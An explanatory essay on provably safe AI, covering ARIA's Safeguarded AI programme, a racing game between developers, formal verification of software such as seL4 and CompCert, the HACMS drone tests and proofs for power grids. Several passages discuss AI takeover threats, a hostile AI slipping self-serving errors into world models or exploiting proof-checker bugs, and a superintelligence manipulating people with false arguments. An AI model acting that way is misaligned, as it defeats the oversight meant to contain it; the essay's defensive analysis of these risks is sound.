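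An appendix to the thesis models the argument about incentives as a game. Two players each choose between a safe design, which has guarantees, and a mainstream design, which doesn't. If there is an accident, both get 0. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and losing to one is worth 0.1. A mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and a safe one has a 0.6% chance. If the players choose the same design, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose differently, the safe player wins only 5% of the time, but a safe winner shares the benefits, so the loser gets at least 99% as much.

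The safe design has a cost, which is the wait. Let *T* be the number of years until the acute risk period ends, and α₀ the fraction of mainstream AI's economic value that safe systems earn until then. After *T* years they earn the full value. Money is worth less the later it arrives, so the model multiplies each year's earnings by a further factor γ = 1/1.0533, based on the American central bank's interest rate at the time. The safe design is then worth a fraction α of the mainstream one:

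$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^{T}) + \gamma^{T}$$

Davidad works through a case with a wait of 10 years and earnings of 16.9%. Here γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

If both players choose the safe design, each expects a payoff of about 0.66, since accidents are rare and the winner shares. If both choose mainstream, they avoid an accident half the time and then get 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, so each expects 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28. If one chooses mainstream and the other safe, the mainstream player expects 0.95 × 0.5 from winning and 0.05 × 0.65 from losing, or about 0.51. The safe player expects 0.05 × 0.66 from winning and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 from losing, or about 0.08.

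| Your choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Once both players have chosen the safe design, neither gains by switching, but the same is true once both are racing. With these payoffs, a player should choose the safe design only if they are at least about 57% sure that the other will too.

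A longer wait changes the players' incentives. ARIA estimated that developers in 2024 expected a wait of 30 years and earnings of 3%, which makes α about 0.23. At that value, both players would rather race than both hold back. For α between about 0.28 and 0.51, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off holding back but each gains by cheating. The demonstrations were partly meant to change developers' expectations. Davidad hoped that a successful programme would shift them to a wait of 13 years and earnings of 6%, which gives an α of about 0.54, just enough for a stag hunt.

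The length of the wait matters far more than the earnings. With a wait of 10 years, neither player would gain by cheating even if safe systems earned nothing in the meantime. With earnings of 5%, this holds only for waits of up to about 14 years, so the limits of 15 years and 5% are approximate.

The result also depends on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. Davidad chose his figure of 50% because it is the least confident one possible and can't be too far wrong in either direction, rather than estimating it from evidence. In the worked case, if both players put the risk of an accident below about 34%, each would gain by cheating on the other. That threshold falls to about 9% with a discount rate of 1% a year, which davidad also considers, because people who care more about the distant future would accept a longer wait for a smaller reduction in risk. The agreement might therefore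 appeal to developers who are already frightened or very patient, but Yudkowsky worries about developers who are neither.

He also worries about the fifth or tenth developer, but this game has only two players. If a player had nine rivals and any one of them could spoil the agreement, each would have to be about 94% reliable for the player to be 57% sure that all nine would keep it. This is only a rough guide, since the payoffs would change too. The game also assumes that the acute risk period ends after *T* years. If verified systems can't defend the world, that period never ends, and with earnings of 16.9% both players would rather race.

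### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a more general case in 2023, when they called proof the only path to controllable AGI. They start from Kurt Gödel's 1929 theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They combine this with the fact that a computer has only a finite number of states, and infer that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

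This is true of a finite machine that somebody has described exactly, but it doesn't show that proof is the only path to safety. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the proof that a safe machine is safe may be far too long for anyone to find, and the flaw in an unsafe one may be equally hard for an attacker to find. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone writing down a proof. Their better argument is that people couldn't know it was safe without one, because a clever adversary can manipulate every other kind of evidence.

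They want to use proof much more widely than ARIA did. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the machine checks the proof before running it. In their hardened world, the locks on drones, chips and DNA synthesisers apply the same idea to physical actions. Tamper-resistant hardware enforces the rules, which are written as "provable contracts". Other contracts control how people may change the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

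They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. One strategy is to have the network do this itself, but they admit that an AI that can put all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI, and by then it could be too late. The other is to have a second AI take the first one apart and extract the code.

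Davidad tried to show that developers would accept restraint because it was in their interest. Tegmark and Omohundro instead want compulsory rules, similar to drug regulation, that require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware won't run code without a proof of compliance. They note that the world's output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Most people would say yes to either, but that doesn't settle which country or company should pay first while its rivals carry on.

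### The formally safe zone

Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more gradual approach. They want to enlarge the "formally safe zone", the part of the world's infrastructure that comes with proofs, because enlarging it makes an AI takeover harder. They think a pause in AI development would be unstable, since other countries could gain by carrying on. They expect governments and companies to demand secure systems only after an AI has caused serious damage, so they want the plans ready by then. They also advise against putting much work into building verified systems with the tools of 2024, because two years later AI might do a year's work in an afternoon.

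They described how things might go well in 2025. Groups interested in provable safety would fine-tune Llama 4, then the next version of Meta's openly available language model, to produce verified software and hardware. Other people would feed it their code and documents and get back proven replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Chipmakers would use it to design secure chips. Governments would sign treaties enforced by hardware, and graphics chips would run only AI models with proven limits.

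Meta did release Llama 4 in April 2025, but the rest didn't happen. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections over the internet. Six months later, ARIA wrote that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. If most of that new code has no proofs, the verified share of the world's software may have shrunk.

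AI improved at least as quickly as Goldhaber and Omohundro expected. Davidad said in the same interview that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. But developers mostly used that ability to write more code, while the scenario required them to replace existing code.

Progress on physical objects has been slower still. One project Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, bet Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it wouldn't work. Goldhaber loses if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and he wins if experts then try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027. He later put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

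The lock is a good test because it is small, yet even here the two sides had to agree on what picking a lock means. Another commenter asked whether a key-shaped device that can sense and adjust its own cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro wants a lock that resists such devices too, and he would physically separate the part that reads the key from the part that stores the right pattern. Engineers could perhaps prove that this design works in their model of the lock. But, as he points out, an attacker may be able to break the model's assumptions. For example, engineers know how steel beams normally bend, but that knowledge won't help if somebody has tampered with the steel at the factory.

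Omohundro's critics also doubted that proofs could cover enough of what people want AI to do. A verifier can calculate the range of a program's possible outputs from the range of its possible inputs, but simple methods quickly lose precision. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1. One commenter objected that in a large neural network, such errors grow until the result is useless. Omohundro replied that better methods keep track of how quantities are related, and that he would in any case make the AI write a simpler program to act in its place. An AI that can't provide a proof, he argued, has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought that applying this rule to every dangerous use would make AI cripplingly uncompetitive. If so, keeping the agreement would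 mean giving up a lot, though in davidad's game it could still hold if the wait was short.

People also disagree about how short the wait can be. Another commenter thought that replacing so much infrastructure would take at least a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work. The commenter accepted that, but worried more about changing what people do and upgrading physical equipment. The lock project supports this worry, because nobody had begun it even though the available AI was improving quickly.

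### What ARIA gave up

ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase first. It had planned to fund one major research effort at a single institution to train AIs that could build world models, find proofs and produce controllers that are easy to verify. In the November 2025 interview, davidad said he had told colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably select none of the teams. He now expected frontier models to acquire many of these abilities anyway. ARIA called off the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It no longer assumed that verified AI would need its own specially trained models.

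This makes the technical side of the plan easier but the strategic side harder. If ordinary frontier models can find the proofs, their developers can also sell them for uses that involve no proofs. The 2024 plan called for secrecy and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the benefits exceeded the risks, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification also works for a harmful one. ARIA always planned to make its tools open-source, but it now expects the commercial laboratories to train the AIs that use them. Davidad hopes the tools will also help the laboratories train better models, since a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

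ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its physical applications, which would have funded work to deploy verified controllers in areas such as power grids, but it let projects already under way run to their scheduled end. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It said rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (People can use dual-use AI for good or harm.) ARIA had assumed that developers could keep the most dangerous abilities behind a safe service, but offering a safer model no longer prevents misuse once anyone can get a dangerous one elsewhere. Davidad's game has the same problem, since the two players' choices matter much less if other people also have the technology.

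The May 2026 thesis by davidad's successor, Nora Ammann, no longer relies on the agreement itself. It turns to resilience because timely international consensus had become less likely. This is consistent with davidad's game, in which the safe design is the better choice only for a player who is fairly confident that the other player will choose it too.

ARIA also acknowledges that its approach still depends partly on alignment. The approach assumes that AI can speed up formal verification without anyone trusting it blindly, but how much help people can get depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. One of ARIA's open questions is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker can't make a hostile AI look for a proof, or stop it from suggesting a world model with a mistake that serves its own aims.

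The 2026 thesis no longer claims that verified AI would end the acute risk period. In 2024, resilience was meant to reduce the danger from rogue AIs to an acceptable level within 15 years, after which people could safely use superhuman AI without restrictions. The new thesis promises a large improvement in resilience but sets no target level of risk and no deadline. The programme finishes at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after that. ARIA's own applications now begin with cybersecurity. Davidad had given a practical reason for moving in that direction, since people find out much sooner whether something works in information technology than in physical systems.

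## Software

Software is better suited to proof than anything else people might want to harden. A program's text determines what a working computer will do with every possible input, so a proof about the program requires no guesses about how a patient's body or a power grid behaves. Engineers still have to decide what the program should do, but they can write that down exactly.

In 2011 the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took over a car by playing a song file in its CD player. The file played perfectly on a PC, but in the car, extra data ran past the end of the memory that the player had reserved for it, which let them run their own code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists three other ways the pair got into the car without touching it: through its Bluetooth connection, its phone link and a repair shop's computer.

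A patch to the CD player stops this one song, while a proof that the player's software never reads or writes outside its own memory stops every song that attacks it this way, including future ones. This property, called memory safety, would probably also have closed the Bluetooth hole, which came from a similar mistake in copying data. But the phone link had a flaw in how the car checked who was calling, and ruling out that kind of flaw requires a different specification.

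### Why code might favour the defender

Attackers usually have the advantage, because a defender has to secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that this advantage results from how people build software today and could change. The claim covers "pure cyber", ARIA's term for operations that consist entirely of sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. The attacker can only choose which bits to send, and succeeds by finding an input that puts the system into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers have specified the permitted behaviour and proved that the program keeps to it, no such input exists.

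Most defences only make attacks harder, and a much cleverer attacker can overcome more difficulty. But a proof can establish that a program has no overflow, and then no amount of intelligence will find one. If Yudkowsky's concession about logical tic-tac-toe applies to anything, it applies to proven software.

A footnote to the call lists what the claim leaves out: social engineering (tricking people), misconfigured systems, tampering with a product before it reaches its user, and physical side channels, such as the power a chip draws while it handles a secret key. ARIA accepts that these problems are serious, and argues that defenders could concentrate on them if they used proof to deal with the rest.

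Even within pure cyber, the claim holds only for the layers that the proof covers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a flaw that wasn't in the source code. Correct instructions can still leak secrets through the chip that runs them. ARIA wants to extend proofs through every layer down to the chip's design, but it admits that today's tools can't do this, often because nobody has described a layer precisely enough to prove anything about it. Chip documentation typically describes the instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and people discover its ambiguities when two chips behave differently.

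### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has become very good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, its developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. ARIA takes these results from Anthropic's own publications.

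*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting engineers to apply for ARIA funding, describes a simple program that took an AI model through the code one file at a time. With little guidance from experts, the model had to look for a weakness that an attacker could use and confirm that the attack succeeded. Fisher and colleagues mention an earlier aid to unskilled attackers, a kit sold in 2010 that combined ten known vulnerabilities into a tool for breaking into computers. Such kits contain only flaws that somebody has already found, whereas an AI model can look for new ones.

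Defenders can use the same ability. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic reported the OpenBSD and Linux flaws, aims to find holes in critical software so that its maintainers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Ammann supports this because a serious attack usually needs several flaws in a row, and every fix makes such a chain harder to complete. If an attack needs three flaws and each has a 20% chance of remaining after patching, the whole chain has a 0.8% chance of still working. However, an attacker who knows a hundred independent chains of this kind still has about a 55% chance that at least one works.

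Ammann worries mainly about time, because better models help both sides find flaws, but defenders also have to install the fixes. They often have to do this on old systems that can't stop running, and operators already have a backlog of patches. Each patch fixes one flaw, and nobody knows how many remain. Even such a carefully audited system had a flaw that survived for 27 years, which suggests that ordinary software has many more.

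Finding and patching flaws is more useful than this suggests. Two people running the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who gets the model first can remove much of what attackers would later find with it. This advantage lasts until a better model is available. Glasswing's published finds show that the model is good at finding flaws, but they don't show whether any remain. A proof can show that one program is free of one class of flaw, but it usually requires rewriting the program, while patching works on the software people already run.

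### Two aircraft under attack

The best evidence that proof stops real attackers comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its aircraft team worked on an open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots. The programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their source code and their documents. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. In one case they connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

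The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software piece by piece, writing much of it in a new language that rules out memory errors. After 16 months, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that this code was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft. The proofs don't show that the quadcopter flies well, and a jammer could still stop messages from arriving. But when the hackers had another six weeks with full access to the code, they failed to break in by radio.

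In the next, harder round, the researchers left in an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application, because designers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. They put it in its own compartment on the quadcopter's mission computer, and the Boeing team set up the helicopter in a similar way. The compartments relied on seL4, a small verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls everything else). The hackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as though they had already broken in. In six weeks they could not get out of it or disturb the flight of either aircraft. During one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air, and it kept flying after its camera application was destroyed.

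ARIA cites HACMS as having protected a manned helicopter. The helicopter went through the security tests and flew with a safety pilot who noticed no difference in its handling, but the in-flight attack that Fisher and colleagues describe was on the quadcopter.

The last phase dealt with attacks outside ARIA's definition of pure cyber. The researchers added a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. In the final demonstration, a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software, and a camera arrived with it already installed. The proofs did not prevent this tampering, but neither attack could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

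People close to the programme wrote this account, and Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive. The tests assumed that the hardware was correct, and the attackers were human professionals with a deadline. The assumptions behind the proofs held up against some capable people who had every document and a strong incentive to find a mistake, but this doesn't show that nobody could have broken in.

### The price of a proof

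ARIA says that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, also counts 9,300 lines (8,700 of C and 600 of assembly), but the original proof covered only 7,500 of them. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. According to NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, 12 of those went into verifying the kernel and 10 into general-purpose tools that other projects could use. ARIA's figure is therefore slightly too high for the whole project and more than double the effort spent on this particular proof. The team thought it could repeat the whole job in less than ten person-years.

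CompCert, a verified compiler, shows a similar discrepancy. ARIA gives it 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years, while Fisher and colleagues give 42,000 lines of code and proof together and three person-years. The compiler probably grew between the two counts. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems, including these:

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
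|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (kernel) | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, without the general tools | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert (compiler) | 42,000 together | 3 | Compiled programs run 12% slower than with a standard compiler (GCC at its -O2 setting) |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 together | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a comparable unverified system |
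| certiKOS (hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark (web browser) | 5,500 together | 0.5 | 24% overhead on ten websites |

Most verified programs are somewhat slower because programmers gain speed by adding special cases, and each special case needs more proof. Most of the systems in the table were also research prototypes that lacked features people expect. For example, the browser, with 5,500 lines of code and proof, had far fewer features than Firefox.

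At ARIA's rate for seL4, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,900 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts, so together they could have verified fewer than two million lines a year. Even at the rate the seL4 team hoped for on a second attempt, a million lines would take almost 1,100 person-years.

Testing and student projects had exposed 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, and some could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack.

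Proofs also need updating when the code changes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had kept seL4's proof up to date through almost a decade of changes, which no other project had done for a proof of that size. Small optimisations took little effort to verify. But one early change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions on which other parts of the proof relied.

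Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should verify only the components that protect the others, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, and use methods that take less effort elsewhere. Facebook, for instance, built a tool called INFER that checks each change to its apps in less than ten minutes. It rules out only a few simple kinds of error, but developers can't submit a change until they have dealt with whatever it finds.

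### AI as the prover

A 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested whether AI could do the expensive part of producing verified software. For each of 12,504 formal specifications, a model has to write a program and whatever the checker needs to confirm that the program meets the specification. Models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean normally expects the author to supply more of the steps.

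Those figures are for 2025 models, and the more impressive results since then are whole pieces of software. In early 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The verified checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* are another example from the same year. In both cases AI produced the kind of software people use, an ability that the benchmark's separate tasks could not show.

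The zlib theorem also shows how much depends on the choice of specification. A library that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem covers only files that the library has compressed, but an attacker would send one made by hand. Programs in Lean normally can't misuse memory, so the new version probably resists the worst of these files, but that protection comes from the language rather than the theorem. A theorem about hostile files would have to specify what the library does with any sequence of bytes.

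In the benchmark, people supplied the specifications and the models did the rest. Ammann thinks it remains hard to get specifications and assumptions right for real systems at scale. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will spend most of their time deciding what to prove.

### Eight weeks at a time

ARIA's call aims to find out how far this can go with software that people would really use. Each funded team works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification against a stated kind of attacker. An independent team, which has been able to watch all the work, then spends a week trying to break the component. In the last week, the builders study the independent team's report and agree on the next target with ARIA. The short cycles let teams choose harder targets as AI improves.

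ARIA expected teams of two to four people with budgets of about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. It allowed each team up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or £1.4 million over seven cycles. That is roughly half of a typical budget, so computing may cost about as much as staff. Teams keep the rights to their software but must publish every specification and proof so that others can inspect them.

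One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified front end for SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. The proof would cover an attacker who has no password but can send any bytes to the server. A single bug in such a program can give an attacker complete control of millions of machines, so one proof could protect a lot of people. Another suggestion is a program that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach one another, even after someone has revoked an old key. It would assume that the system that issues identities is trustworthy, so it would not rule out a criminal getting into the network by bribing someone to register his laptop.

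ARIA is also interested in the software that runs AI models. A flaw in that software could let a thief copy a model's weights, and theft is one way dangerous AI spreads in Yudkowsky's scenario.

The call offered £20 million for three to six building teams and one attacking team, but ARIA funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. On that schedule, the first week of attacks falls in mid-October, so there is no evidence yet of how well the components withstand attack. ARIA is still taking applications and reviews them every quarter. It will judge teams partly on whether anyone is likely to adopt what they build, a test HACMS did not have to meet before its first successes.

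### How proofs fail

The most common worry about a verified program is that it may perfectly implement the wrong specification. NICTA counted about 150 errors in seL4's specification, nearly as many as in its C code. The team found these because the specification disagreed with the program or broke a rule it was supposed to follow. If the team had made the same mistake everywhere, the proof would have succeeded without revealing it.

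A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues state in *seL4* that their original proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up routine are correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel does the same as the source code. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove, because the hardware's behaviour depends on details that manufacturers may not publish.

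The programming-language researcher John Regehr built a tool that generates random programs to find errors in compilers. By 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert's front end, which nobody had verified, and in its description of the hardware. In the verified middle of CompCert, Regehr's group spent about six years of processor time searching and found none of the errors it had found in every other compiler. An attacker would presumably target the parts that the proofs don't cover.

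The proof checker is another possible weak point. Cheating it may be harder than cheating a set of tests, as ARIA (2025) argued, but an AI that succeeds whenever the checker accepts its proof can also succeed by finding a bug that makes the checker accept a false one. In its 2026 call, ARIA expects AI-driven searches to find such bugs relentlessly, and it lists verifying the checkers among its targets. Metamath's 300-line checker is easy to read, but many people use larger proof systems, which have more code that could contain a mistake. Running two independently written checkers on the same proof would help, unless both have the same flaw.

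Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, made a more general objection in reply to Goldhaber and Omohundro. He fears that someone will prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in the definition of "safe". He says cryptographers still make both mistakes after decades of practice, and he expects proofs about an advanced AI to be much more error-prone. Omohundro answered that the research he is calling for includes working out the classes of attack and what the rules should guarantee against them. Dai replied that cryptographers had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

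Machine checking deals with most of Dai's first worry, since cryptographers have traditionally written their proofs for human readers, who miss errors. It doesn't help with definitions, and how serious this is depends on the property. Programmers have long understood memory safety and mostly agree on what it means. "Only authorised devices can connect" is harder to define but probably manageable. Dai also asks how anyone would define whether an AI has "subverted" a person or a robot without referring to their goals. Nobody has a specification for that, so proofs about software can't rely on one.

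### What perfect code would leave

ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. It takes the total cost from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for 2020. On these figures, flawless code would save £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion a year but would not prevent the other £3 trillion to £3.5 trillion in costs. ARIA more cautiously claims something like £1 trillion a year or more.

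The 30–40% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from reports by Google Cloud and Verizon that mainly count breaches, and a breach through a code flaw may cost more or less than one that begins with a deceptive email. ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes badly configured systems, but its explanation of the figure mentions only phishing, social engineering and supply-chain attacks. If the figure includes configuration mistakes, proofs about code would save less than it suggests.

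Attackers would also adapt. If a third of those who now use code flaws switched to tricking employees and did just as much damage, a 35% reduction in damage would fall to about 23%. But perfect code would also limit the damage from some of the remaining 60–70% of break-ins. An intruder who steals a password usually wants to reach the rest of the network, and often needs a flaw in the code to do so. The HACMS hackers, who began with administrator rights, got no further than the compartment they started in. Perfect code might therefore prevent less than 35% of break-ins but reduce the damage by more than 35%.

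Most of the money in these estimates presumably goes to ordinary criminals, who use whatever method is cheapest, so it would be a mistake to treat the remainder as 60–70% of the danger from a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence would need only one route that works, and might well choose to persuade someone. Dai imagines an AI using a convincing but false argument to talk the owner of an impregnable fortress out of his own goals, which leaves the fortress intact but makes it unclear whether he still has what it was built to protect.

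### Replacing old code

Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing programs. Engineers who start with old code have to work out what it should do from the code and its documentation, and the original programmers did not try to make it easy to verify. Writing the code and the proof together is easier, so hardening the world's software mostly means replacing it or isolating it.

Protecting old software with verified components is quicker than replacing it. Fisher and colleagues compare this to making an old house safe from earthquakes by raising it, building new foundations and putting it back. For power companies and hospitals that can't shut down, ARIA favours verified components that fit around existing systems, such as a gateway between an old control system and the outside world. The old system still has its flaws, but attackers have to get through the gateway to reach them.

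Even so, HACMS planned three phases of 18 months each for a handful of vehicles, with expert teams and no customers to satisfy. AI can now speed up much of the writing and proving, but it can't shorten the rest of the schedule much. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway while a reporter was driving it, and the demonstration led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. An operator who has delayed known patches because the plant can't stop is unlikely to replace the whole operating system.

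Owners may not want to pay for it either. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has traditionally not held software makers responsible for damage from their mistakes. They thought full proof would probably always be too expensive for businesses such as online entertainment unless regulators, courts or insurers demanded it. Cheap AI-written proofs weaken that argument, though a company still has to test the new program, move its data and retrain its staff.

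Ammann compares the task to the huge, successful effort before the year 2000, when thousands of teams corrected programs that stored the year as two digits. But those teams were looking for one known kind of mistake and could usually correct it where they found it, while a verified replacement changes much more of the system. They also knew their deadline. Ammann admits that nobody knows it this time, which makes it easy for the owner of a working system to put the job off for another year.

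## Power grids and other physical systems

A power company can formally verify its control software like any other software. But keeping the lights on also depends on turbines, weather, overhead lines and what millions of people are doing. A proof that the lights will stay on has to start from a mathematical description of all this. If the description is wrong, the lights can go out even if every step of the proof is correct.

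Defending a grid against attack takes two proofs, and completing one gives engineers almost no information about whether the other holds. They have to show that the controller keeps the grid stable when it works as designed, which is a question about physics. They also have to show that attackers can't reach or alter the controller, which is mostly a question about software.

### Losing a power station

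In a 50 Hz grid, the large generators all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current. If a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. The remaining generators supply the missing power from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, equipment starts to disconnect itself, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

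The inertia constant measures the energy in that motion. A constant of 5 seconds means the spinning machines could supply the grid's full rated power for 5 seconds from their motion alone. Suppose the failed station leaves the grid short by 2% of that power and nobody does anything. The machines then lose 0.4% of their energy every second. Energy depends on the square of speed, so their speed falls by half that percentage, and the frequency falls by 50 × 0.02 / (2 × 5) = 0.1 Hz per second. If the grid can tolerate a drop of 0.5 Hz, the operators have 5 seconds to respond.

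Suppose the grid has batteries that take 1 second to respond and then raise their output steadily, covering the whole shortfall 4 seconds later. The frequency falls by 0.1 Hz before the batteries respond and by another 0.2 Hz while their output rises. It stops falling at 49.7 Hz, and slower reserves can then bring it back to 50 Hz.

To prove this, engineers can use a *barrier certificate*, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or less at the start and positive in every unsafe state, and it must never rise while the controller is running. The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the batteries, this rule works:

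$$B = d + 500\,g^2 - 0.5$$

Here *d* is how far the frequency has fallen, in hertz, and *g* is the fraction of the grid's power that is still missing. The middle term is the further drop expected before the batteries make up the missing power. When they start to respond, *d* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.02, so *B* is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2. From then on, *d* grows exactly as fast as the middle term shrinks, so *B* stays at −0.2. A drop of more than 0.5 Hz would make *B* positive, so no such drop can happen. The danger score for the insulin pump is similar, but it also has to account for chance.

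Engineers would normally prove this for a range of conditions. The same batteries keep the drop within 0.5 Hz for any shortfall up to 2%, provided the inertia constant is at least 3 seconds. That condition matters more as grids add solar panels, which have no heavy rotor, so a sunny day can leave a grid with much less inertia than usual. Engineers can assume less inertia to be safe, but then they have to buy more or faster batteries.

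If the shortfall is 10%, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second and reaches the limit after 1 second, just as the batteries begin to respond. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only shortfalls of up to 2%.

On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace the largest single source running at the time. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station failed at almost the same time. Many small generators also disconnected because of how their owners had set the protective relays. The combined loss was well above the reserve, so the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic switches cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid.

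Planning for the loss of one large source usually makes sense, because independent failures rarely coincide. If two stations each fail without warning five times a year, they will fail in the same minute about once in 21,000 years. But an attacker who can switch off both will do so at the same time. Omohundro says in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI* that ordinary probability is enough for events an adversary can't affect, but not for events that look random but that the adversary can affect. Engineers who want to prove that a grid can withstand attackers therefore have to decide how many stations an attacker could switch off at once, a number they can't derive mathematically.

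### Proofs for a whole grid

A barrier certificate shows that a system stays out of danger. Engineers also want to know that the system settles down after a disturbance, and for this they use a *Lyapunov function*. Like a barrier certificate, it gives every state a number, but this number is lowest at the state the engineers want and decreases over time from any other state. The total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way, so the marble ends up at the bottom. For a grid, engineers often start from the energy of the generators as they swing ahead of and behind one another.

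The battery example described the grid with only two numbers. A simple model of ten generators needs about twenty, an angle and a speed for each. If a checker divided each number's range into ten parts, it would have 10²⁰ combinations to examine, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. ARIA admits that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible.

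ARIA hopes instead to train neural networks to serve as certificates. One network controls the grid and another learns a function that behaves like *B*. The checker looks for states in which that function breaks one of the rules, and any it finds go back into the training. People don't have to trust the training, only the final check. But that check has to cover every state, so the certificate must have a structure that lets the checker handle enormous numbers of states at once.

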